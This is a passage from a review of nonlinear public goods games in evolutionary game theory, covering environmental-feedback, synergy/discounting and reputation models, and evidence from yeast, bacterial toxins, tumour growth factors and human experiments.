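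Random noise can also damp cycles. Chen, Guan and Wu (2026), in *Fluctuating resource availability stabilizes coexistence beyond the oscillatory tragedy of the commons*, study two-player games with the same kind of environmental equation, where the trace again doesn't depend on the feedback speed. They add zero-mean noise to the amount of resource available to players. Because reproduction depends nonlinearly on payoffs, the noise adds a net term proportional to $(\tfrac12-x)$ to the gain from cooperating. This term favours whichever type is in the minority.

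A little noise can make the swings die down if they would otherwise neither grow nor shrink. Stopping swings that would otherwise grow takes stronger noise. In one example with $\theta = 2$, the noise needs a standard deviation above 0.75, even though resource availability is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would often push availability below 0 or above 1, so this result is less realistic than the one for weak noise.

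### Unequal synergy and discounting

Synergistic and discounting groups need not depart from linearity by the same amount. If $w$ is $1+\delta_s$ in the first and $1-\delta_d$ in the second, limit cycles occur when $r$ is above $N$ but below

$$\frac{N}{\delta_s+\delta_d}\left[\frac{\delta_s}{(1-\delta_d x^*)^{N-2}}+\frac{\delta_d}{(1+\delta_s x^*)^{N-2}}\right].$$

With groups of five and $\theta = 2$, the upper limit for cycles is 5.56 when the strengths of synergy and discounting are both 0.4. Doubling the strength of synergy raises the limit to 5.94, doubling the strength of discounting raises it to 6.52, and doubling both raises it to 7.57.

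Discounting also determines when the other outcomes above $r = N$ are stable. Full cooperation requires $r(1-\delta_d)^{N-1} > N$. This condition doesn't depend on $\delta_s$ because no synergistic groups remain when everyone cooperates. As discounting gets stronger, the outcome changes from full cooperation to coexistence in discounting groups, then to a mixture with both types of group and, if $r$ is low enough, to cycles.

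When $r$ is below $N$ in Jiang and colleagues' model, full defection is the only stable equilibrium, however strong the synergy is. Changing $\delta_s$ affects which unstable equilibria exist and the path the population takes to full defection. Jiang and colleagues describe synergy in this range as an amplifier that helps small clusters of cooperators, but their population is well mixed, so it has no clusters.

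### Local feedback in a fluctuating environment

Players may influence local conditions while wider conditions change for other reasons. A crowdsourcing project can adjust its rewards, for example, but can't control the economy. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks*, combine the two. The synergy factor $w$ represents the global environment, and cooperators and defectors have separate multiplication factors, $r_C$ and $r_D$. With $c = 1$, the average payoffs are

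$$P_C = \frac{r_C}{N}\,\frac{1-w(1-x+wx)^{N-1}}{1-w}-1, \qquad P_D = \frac{r_D}{N}\,\frac{1-(1-x+wx)^{N-1}}{1-w}.$$

The local feedback uses the same rule that Shao and colleagues used for linear returns, but with these payoffs. The cooperators' factor $r_C$ falls when their total payoff is more than $\theta$ times that of defectors and rises when it is less. $r_C$ always stays below $N$, and $r_D$ is constant.

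If $w$ is constant, the mixed equilibrium has the same share of cooperators as with linear returns, $\theta/(1+\theta)$, and is again stable only if feedback is fast enough. Feedback speed affects stability here, unlike in the 2025 model, because $r_C$ is self-limiting, which makes the second diagonal entry of the Jacobian negative and proportional to $\varepsilon$. The table gives results for groups of four with $\theta = 2$, $r_D = 1$ and $r_C$ between 1.5 and 3.5.

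| Synergy factor w | Cooperators' factor at the mixture | Feedback speed needed for stability | Is full cooperation also stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.40 | 0.29 | No |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.44 | No |
| 1.2 | 1.68 | 1.06 | Yes |

Synergy makes full cooperation easier to sustain but makes it harder for cooperators and defectors to coexist. Each additional cooperator increases the advantage of cooperating by more than the last one did, which amplifies swings. The equilibrium value of $r_C$ is also closer to its lower limit, where $r_C$ adjusts slowly.

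Jiang and colleagues then let $w$ alternate between 1.3 and 0.7, with $\theta = 0.5$ and $r_D = 0.6$. The mixture is stable only if the feedback speed is at least 2.86 when $w = 1.3$ and at least 1.45 when $w = 0.7$. They tested three feedback speeds and three periods of alternation, from about 6 to about 630 time units.

| Feedback speed ε | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | Full defection or full cooperation, for all three periods |
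| 2.5 | Lasting coexistence is also possible, but only for the shortest period |
| 6 | Lasting coexistence is also possible for all three periods |

Coexistence is cyclical because each change in $w$ moves the equilibrium. In another example, cooperators make up 50% of the mixture at both values of $w$, but $r_C$ is 1.87 when $w = 1.3$ and 2.92 when $w = 0.7$. Each equilibrium lies within the range of starting points that lead to the other, so the population moves back and forth between them. In larger groups, a smaller range of starting points leads to such a cycle.

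Whether fluctuation helps cooperation depends on what it is compared with. At $\varepsilon = 2.5$, rapid alternation allows coexistence that constant synergy would not. But if $w$ were always 1, the average of the two values, coexistence would need a speed of only 1.77. Slow alternation therefore destroys a mixture that would be stable in this constant environment, and fast alternation only preserves it.

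Fluctuation makes full cooperation stable under a wider range of conditions. With $w$ fixed at 1 and the same limits on $r_C$, full cooperation is stable only if $r_D$ is below 0.67. Averaging the gain near full cooperation over the two phases raises the limit on $r_D$ to 0.82, because synergy adds more to the last contribution than discounting takes away. Full defection remains stable in every case.

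In a third version, $w$ depends on the share of cooperators too. It is 1.3 when that share is below a threshold and 0.7 otherwise. The cycle disappears and the population can settle at the usual mixture, where $w$ depends on whether that mixture is below the threshold. If the threshold is high, a second stable mixture may appear at the lowest value of $r_C$.

### Reputation that creates synergy

In the models described so far in this section, feedback depends on cooperation in the whole population. Zhou, Li and Wang (2018), in *Coevolution of nonlinear group interactions and strategies in well-mixed and structured populations*, found that the effect of feedback can reverse when it depends on local cooperation instead. Network structure hindered cooperation when the nonlinear return improved with cooperation across the population, but the feedback made it easier for cooperators to take over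 when the return improved with cooperation nearby.

*Reputation-based synergy and discounting mechanism promotes cooperation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses local feedback of this second kind, but bases it on past behaviour. Players on a square lattice form groups of five with their neighbours. Each has a reputation between 0 and 100, which rises by one when the player cooperates and falls by one when it defects. A group has $w = 1+\delta$ if its members' average reputation reaches a threshold $A$, and $w = 1-\delta$ otherwise. At $\delta = 0.1$, a fifth contribution is worth 1.46 times the first in a reputable group and 0.66 times the first in a disreputable one.

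With a linear return, cooperators survived above $r = 3.74$ and took over above 5.49. With $A = 50$, the reputation rule helped them at lower returns. At $r = 3.5$, cooperators died out with $\delta = 0.04$, coexisted with defectors with $\delta = 0.05$ and took over with $\delta = 0.15$. Clusters of cooperators built good reputations and became synergistic, while groups of defectors faced discounting.

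Raising the threshold gradually reduced cooperation when $\delta$ was small. When $\delta$ was large, raising it made little difference up to a certain level, above which cooperation suddenly collapsed. Zhu and colleagues explain that above that level, clusters of cooperators take so long to reach the threshold for synergy that defectors invade them first. For example, a group with an average reputation of 50 needs at least 20 rounds of full cooperation to reach a threshold of 70.

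The rule introduces synergy as well as reputation, so comparing it with a linear game doesn't isolate the effect of reputation. A better comparison is with a threshold of $A = 0$, where every group is synergistic whatever its members have done. At $r = 3.3$ and $\delta = 0.1$, raising the threshold from zero hardly changed the share of cooperators over a wide range. Reputation therefore seems to preserve the benefit of synergy without granting synergy to every group, but it adds little further cooperation. A low threshold of 10 slightly raised cooperators' average payoff, while higher thresholds reduced the payoffs of both types, especially defectors.

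Zhu and colleagues tested only square lattices and gave all groups the same threshold and the same $\delta$. *Reputation assimilation mechanism for sustaining cooperation* (2025) describes a related model in which the return is linear but each group's multiplication factor depends on the reputation of its central player.

### Groups that move between two games

Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, let each group switch between two linear games. Their 1,000 players belong to overlapping groups of equal size. In each group, the return on a contribution to each member, $r/N$, is either high or low. Whenever a player has had a chance to change strategy, all of its groups are assigned a game again. A group with $k$ cooperators gets the high return with probability

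$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ every group gets the high return, and as $\alpha$ increases, defectors reduce the probability of getting it more. At $\alpha = 2$, one defector reduces this probability to 64% in a group of five and to 25% in a pair.

This rule amounts to a nonlinear return. A group's game is redrawn whenever its composition can change, so its average return depends only on its current number of cooperators:

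$$\frac{r(k)}{N} = \text{low return} + (\text{high return} - \text{low return})\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ lowers the average return in mixed groups but leaves it unchanged in groups made up only of cooperators. It therefore lowers the payoffs of both cooperators and defectors, and the outcome depends on which type loses more.

In simulations where the high return was only slightly better than the low one, raising $\alpha$ made cooperation collapse if the low return couldn't sustain it, and left cooperation about the same if it could. When the high return was sufficiently better, raising $\alpha$ increased cooperation, even in some cases where the low return alone would have led to full defection. Groups of cooperators then kept the high return while mixed groups lost it, so defectors had less to exploit.

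History matters only if $\alpha$ depends on a group's current game. Let $\alpha_1$ be its value for groups with the high return and $\alpha_2$ its value for groups with the low return. Wei and colleagues tested this case with groups of three and a low return of 0.8. When the high return was 0.89 and $\alpha_2$ was above zero, cooperation did best with a large $\alpha_1$, which quickly removed the high return from groups with defectors. At $\alpha_2 = 0$, every low-return group regained the high return at its next assignment, even if it was full of defectors.

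When the high return was 0.86, raising both values led to collapse. About 91% of high-return groups contained a defector, so strict rules removed the high return from most groups before enough cooperative ones could form. Under a strict rule, the high return must therefore be large enough for cooperators to spread despite these losses.

These results come only from simulations, although Wei and colleagues found similar effects of group size when they mixed groups of different sizes. Their players also copy the highest earner in a group, which is stronger selection than in many of the earlier models. There are only two possible games, groups remember only the current one, and players don't anticipate how their choices will affect the next.

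## Evidence from microbes, tumours and human experiments

To test a nonlinear model, researchers have to measure how the benefit changes with the amount of the public good, then let cooperators and defectors compete and check whether their shares change as that curve predicts. Few studies do both. The best examples use yeast and cancer cells, because researchers can add the public good to a culture and count each type of cell. In experiments with people, the experimenter chooses the benefit curve and only has to measure how players respond to it.

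### Yeast cells that share sugar

Baker's yeast grows best on glucose and fructose. If only sucrose is available, cells can make invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two sugars. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, the cell that makes the enzyme captures only about 1% of the resulting sugar, and the rest diffuses away to other cells.

In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast* (2009), Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden measured how fast yeast grows at different glucose concentrations and had invertase producers compete with a strain that can't make the enzyme and so avoids the burden of making it. Between 0.001% and 0.03% glucose, the growth rate per hour was roughly $0.44\,G^{0.15}$, where $G$ is the concentration in percent. Thirty times as much glucose therefore raised growth by only about two thirds, from 0.16 to 0.26 per hour.

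A simple calculation shows what this curve implies. Suppose that producers keep a fraction $a$ of the sugar they release and the rest spreads evenly through a large culture. If growth in a culture of producers is 1 before subtracting the cost $c$, the gain from producing when a share $x$ of cells produce is

$$[a+(1-a)x]^{0.15} - [(1-a)x]^{0.15} - c.$$

With $a = 0.01$, the gain is $0.50 - c$ when producers are very rare and $0.0015 - c$ when almost every cell produces. The two types therefore coexist at any cost between 0.15% and 50% of maximum growth. If growth were proportional to sugar, the gain would be $a - c$ at every $x$, and one type would always displace the other. The table compares the two cases at a cost of 2.5%.

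| Sugar that producers keep | If growth were proportional to sugar | With the measured growth curve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Producers die out | Producers die out |
| 1% | Producers die out | Coexistence, 3% producers |
| 10% | Producers take over | Coexistence, 56% producers |

Coexistence in a large culture therefore requires both diminishing returns and some private benefit. If producers keep no extra sugar for themselves, every cell gets the same amount, and the shape of the curve doesn't affect which type grows faster.

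The calculation probably exaggerates the advantage of rare producers. It extends the growth curve below the sugar levels that were measured, and yeast can also take up some sucrose without splitting it first, as MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*. Non-producers can therefore grow even without glucose from producers.

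The competition experiments agreed with the qualitative prediction, with the two strains converging on a stable mixture in most cases. According to *Games microbes play*, each strain did better than the other when rare, so either could invade a population of the other. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* notes that producers can instead take over or die out, depending on the cost of making invertase and the fraction of sugar they capture. The formula above has the same three outcomes.

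The model treats the cost of being a producer as constant, but normal yeast cells make less invertase when glucose is plentiful. They therefore mostly cooperate when competing with cheaters, and the cost of being a producer is lower among other producers. As a result, the measured growth curve is enough to explain coexistence, but not to predict the exact mixture.

*Games microbes play* also reports that spatial structure always helped cooperation in the yeast experiments, contrary to a well-known theoretical result for the snowdrift game. In the lattice simulations described earlier, whether structure helped depended on the update rule. It helped when offspring replaced neighbours, which seems closer than imitation to how yeast spreads.

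In a later yeast experiment, changes in the shares of the two strains altered the total number of cells, which in turn affected each strain's success. Depending on the starting mixture, either the strains coexisted stably or the population collapsed because it had too few cooperators. A growth curve measured at one population density wouldn't be enough to predict these outcomes.

MacLean and colleagues found that a mixture of producers and non-producers can grow better as a group than producers alone. With a production cost of 2.5%, the calculation above instead predicts that average growth is highest when every cell produces. Sugar must therefore affect growth in some way besides the diminishing returns in the growth rate.

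It's less clear that wild yeast plays this game. MacLean and colleagues describe wild-caught strains as differing in whether they can make invertase. But Bozdag and Greig (2014), in *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*, examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all produced it. The only genetic variants were three strains from sucrose-rich nectar, which made more invertase than the others. Differences in invertase production may therefore reflect local sucrose levels rather than cheating. The laboratory results show that the measured curve can maintain coexistence, but not that it does so in the wild.

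### Synthetic bacteria and crystal toxins

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2010) built a public goods game into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producer cells release a signalling molecule that switches on antibiotic resistance in both producers and non-producers. Archetti (2013), in *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells*, cites this work as evidence that microbes respond nonlinearly to public goods. In an earlier experiment with the system, the share of producers fell in every mixed culture but rose in the combined population, an example of Simpson's paradox. This mechanism differs from the one that produces a stable mixture in a single yeast culture.

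The insect-killing bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* may have a return closer to a threshold. Its cells make crystal toxins that perforate the insect's gut. Too little toxin leaves the bacteria outside the host's tissues, and once they get in, more toxin brings no further benefit. The toxin can make up as much as 35% of a cell's dry mass, and cells that don't make it produce about 30% more spores on average. Patel, Raymond and colleagues (2019), in *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria*, model the chance of infection as

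$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-k)}},$$

where $T$ is the group's total toxin and $k$ is the amount that gives an even chance of infection. In their main example, $k = 2$ and each producer makes 0.17 units of toxin, at the cost of 11% of its growth. An even chance therefore takes about 12 producers.

This curve is much gentler than a strict threshold. Even without toxin, the chance of infection is 12%, and a lone producer raises it to 14%, which is enough to make production worthwhile. Their equations imply that producers take over in random groups of up to seven cells. In larger groups the two types coexist, with 64% producers in groups of ten and 29% in groups of 20. Patel and colleagues therefore predict that cheats do best when they are rare and when many bacteria infect each host.

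These predictions depend on an infection curve that Patel and colleagues assumed rather than measured. The 30% difference in spore production implies a cost of 23%, not 11%. If a producer had that cost but made only 0.17 units of toxin, it would lose by producing in every group, and cheats would take over. If it made twice as much toxin, a lone producer would again gain by producing. Researchers therefore need to measure both the cost and how the chance of infection rises with dose to know which game describes the bacteria.

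### Growth factors in pancreatic tumours

Many cancer cells release growth factors, which help neighbouring cells survive and divide. In *Heterogeneity for IGF-II production maintained by public goods dynamics*, Archetti, Ferraro and Christofori tested whether this makes tumours a public goods game. They used two lines of mouse pancreatic tumour cells, one that produces insulin-like growth factor II (IGF-II) and one that lacks the gene for it.

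On their own, the non-producers grew more slowly. Their growth followed an S-shaped curve as the researchers added IGF-II, and with enough of it they outgrew the producers, which suggests that making IGF-II slows a cell's growth. Non-producers also grew faster in liquid taken from producer cultures and again outgrew the producers there, so they could benefit from the growth factor without making it.

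Archetti and colleagues then mixed the two lines in different starting proportions and varied the amount of serum, a supplement containing growth factors and nutrients. More serum makes the producers' own IGF-II less valuable, which raises the cost-to-benefit ratio. The table compares the predictions for an S-shaped return with the results.

| Cost relative to benefit | Prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|
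| High (much serum) | Producers die out | Producers declined rapidly with 10% serum |
| Intermediate | Coexistence, unless producers start below a threshold | Coexistence, but producers sometimes died out from low starting shares |
| Low (little serum) | More producers, possibly all | Producers increased, but non-producers did not disappear completely |

Measurements after five days of growth supported the prediction of a threshold. At lower serum levels, the producers' share of the culture fell when they were very rare or very common and rose in between. Adding IGF-II had much the same effect as adding serum. Mixed cultures also grew fastest at intermediate shares of producers, which is consistent with a benefit that levels off before all the cells are producers.

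This is stronger evidence for an S-shaped return than coexistence alone, because the yeast curve would also produce coexistence but would not create a barrier to rare producers. The test is only qualitative, however, because the researchers measured growth against IGF-II concentration, whereas the model requires the benefit from each additional producer. To convert one into the other, one would need to know how many cells share the growth factor. Kimmel and colleagues, who fitted their own growth model to the data, note that nobody measured this number in the experiments.

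The missing number, group size, makes a large difference. In one illustration, Archetti and colleagues use groups of 30 cells and a benefit curve that is steepest when 20% of the cells are producers. One more producer then adds at most about 9% of the maximum benefit. With 300 cells and the same curve, it adds at most 0.9%, so producers and non-producers would coexist only if the cost of producing were about a tenth as large.

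Archetti and colleagues suggest that the game could explain why tumours return after treatments that block growth factors. With less of the factor, more cells must produce it to achieve the same benefit, and the population could shift to a mixture with more producers. In Archetti's 2013 simulations, such treatments worked only if they removed almost all of the growth factor almost immediately. The cell-culture experiments support the underlying game, but they don't test whether this shift causes relapse in patients.

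### Diffusion or the shape of the benefit?

Growth factors and enzymes spread through space, so whether producers and non-producers coexist might depend on how these molecules diffuse and not on the shape of the benefit. In a two-dimensional model by Borenstein and colleagues, which had a smooth diffusion gradient and a linear benefit, the two types never coexisted. They usually coexisted in an earlier model by Archetti, which had a fixed diffusion range and an S-shaped benefit. Because the models differed in both diffusion and benefit shape, it wasn't clear which explained the different results.

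In *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations*, Archetti (2014) varied the shape of the benefit and the gradient separately on a lattice of 900 cells. With a linear benefit, one type always died out, whatever the gradient. With an S-shaped benefit, the types coexisted over a wide range of costs, and the gradient again had little effect. Steadily diminishing returns allowed coexistence only for a narrow range of parameters.

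The difference arises at the boundary between a cluster of producers and a cluster of non-producers. About half the cells near a straight boundary are producers, even as it moves. Suppose 20 cells share the molecule and production costs 10% of the maximum benefit. If the benefit curve is steepest when half the cells are producers, one more producer at the boundary adds about 12% of the maximum benefit, so producers can advance. If the curve is steepest at 10% or 90% producers, one more adds only 1% or 1.5%, and non-producers advance until they take over.

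Allen, Gore and Nowak, in *Spatial dilemmas of diffusible public goods*, emphasise diffusion instead. They represent a colony and the movement of the molecule as networks, and find that cooperation does better when diffusion is slow and producers keep more of what they make. This doesn't contradict Archetti's result, which concerns a different question. Allen and colleagues assume a linear benefit and a finite population in which one type eventually takes over, so they calculate which type selection favours rather than whether both persist.

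Diffusion also matters in Archetti's own models, because when the molecule travels further, more cells share it and producers become less common. It makes little difference whether the concentration falls gradually with distance or drops abruptly. A researcher could therefore ignore the exact gradient but would still need the size of the neighbourhood, which is missing from the IGF-II experiments.

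Another account, *Share, but unequally*, attributes coexistence in tumours to producers receiving more of the growth factor than their neighbours do. The yeast calculation suggests that nonlinearity could also play a role. Unequal sharing gives producers an advantage, and the nonlinear response makes that advantage depend on how common they are. *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* also describes a yeast population in which cooperation spread as producers kept more of the good. Measuring both the response and the retained share would show how much each contributes.

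A stable mixture of cells is therefore weak evidence for any particular mechanism. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* (Coggan and Page, 2022) lists chance in finite populations, assortment and nonlinearity as possible reasons why cooperation survives in tumours. Coggan and Page knew of no linear public good in a living organism, and neither did Archetti and Scheuring a decade earlier, so nonlinearity deserves attention even where another mechanism supports cooperation.

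### People facing linear and threshold returns

Laboratory studies of cooperation in humans have mostly used linear returns, as *Why humans might help strangers* notes. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, compared linear and threshold returns among students at Beijing Normal University. In the two-player experiments, 550 people played the linear game and 554 played the threshold game. Each person played about 20 rounds with one partner, then switched roles and played again with a new partner.

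Each pair had 48 tokens per round, split 24–24 or 36–12. Players could also differ in productivity, the number by which the experimenters multiplied their contributions. Inequality was "aligned" if the player with more tokens was more productive, and "misaligned" if that player was less productive. In the linear game, average productivity was 1.6 and the two players shared the pool equally. In the threshold game, each player received 20 tokens if the pool reached half its maximum size, and nothing otherwise.

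With equal players, the linear game is a standard dilemma in which players get back 0.8 tokens for each token they contribute. In the threshold game, equal players must contribute 24 tokens together. If one gives 12, the other does best by also giving 12, which raises that player's payoff from 24 to 32. If one gives nothing, the other would have to give 24 tokens to receive a reward of 20. Both players giving nothing and both giving 12 are therefore equilibria.

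In the linear game, people contributed about 70% of their tokens when they were equal, when only productivity differed, and when inequality was aligned, but only about 55% when it was misaligned. Aligned inequality produced the largest gain in total payoff because the more productive players had more to contribute. Both players contributed all their tokens in 43.5% of rounds under aligned inequality, compared with 26.1% when only endowments differed and 18.3% under misaligned inequality.

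In the threshold game, unequal endowments made pairs reach the threshold less often and earn less in total, whether or not the better-endowed player was more productive. Pairs struggled most in the early rounds, when many contributed too little or more than they needed. Wang and colleagues suggest that unequal players disagreed about what was fair. The table shows two ways of dividing the required contribution when endowments differ but productivities don't.

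| Rule | Richer player gives | Poorer player gives | Richer player's payoff | Poorer player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same share of endowment | 18 | 6 | 38 | 26 |
| Same number of tokens | 12 | 12 | 44 | 20 |

Both agreements are equilibria, but each player prefers a different one. In the linear game, contributing everything is a more obvious target, and it gives both players the same payoff even if they start with different endowments.

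In the linear game, people gave more after their partner had given more. In the threshold game, this relationship was weak or negative, which makes sense because a larger contribution from one player leaves less for the other to provide. Wang and colleagues reproduced many of the results with a learning model in which players respond to their partner's last contribution and dislike unequal contributions. The best-fitting strength of that dislike differed between the two games, and a single set of values for both games fitted less well. The model therefore describes these results better than it would predict behaviour under a new benefit curve.

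Another 588 people played in groups of four. Aligned inequality again produced the largest gain in the linear game, and both aligned and misaligned inequality lowered payoffs in the threshold game. The four-player results are a useful check because the two-player threshold results partly compare new data with data from a 2023 study, including the treatment with equal players.

The experiment shows that the benefit curve can change the effect of inequality, but it doesn't isolate the curve's effect on cooperation, because the linear and threshold games also differ in how much the group can gain. With equal players, full contribution in the linear game raises the total payoff by 60%, while the best outcome in the threshold game raises it by 33%.

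### Games with a partial contribution at equilibrium

Economists have also studied games in which the best choice is to contribute some tokens but not all. Claudia Keser (1996), in *Voluntary contributions to a public good when partial contribution is a dominant strategy*, gave players 20 tokens and made each further token they kept worth less than the last. A player did best by contributing seven, whatever the others did, but on average people contributed more. Overcontribution therefore isn't limited to linear games, where the equilibrium is to contribute nothing and players can err only by contributing too much.

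However, Keser's game doesn't test the mechanism behind coexistence. The tokens that players kept had a nonlinear value, but the return from the public good was linear. A player's best contribution was therefore the same whatever others did, whereas in the discounting game contributing benefits a player only when few others contribute.

A more direct test would change the curvature while keeping the value of full cooperation constant. The next table gives the $w$ model's predictions for such a test in a large population with random groups. Each group has five members, contributing costs 1, and five contributions are always worth 20 in total.

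| Synergy factor w | First contribution is worth | Fifth contribution is worth | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.95 | 2.44 | Coexistence, 21% cooperators |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Defection takes over |
| 1.2 | 2.69 | 5.57 | Full defection below 84% cooperators, full cooperation above |

Full cooperation earns the same reward in all three games, so differences between them would come from how the return changes as more players cooperate. Starting some sessions with many cooperators and others with few would distinguish coexistence from bistability, as the mixed cultures of tumour cells did.

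Even this design would test learning, not genetic evolution. People in a laboratory know the rules, remember what others did and care about fairness. The replicator equation includes none of these. Regularly reshuffling the groups would reduce the influence of reciprocity, which seems to have sustained contributions in Wang and colleagues' linear game. Showing players what others earned would help them copy successful strategies. If contributions still differed from the predictions, the reason would probably be how people choose, since the experimenter would have set the benefit curve.
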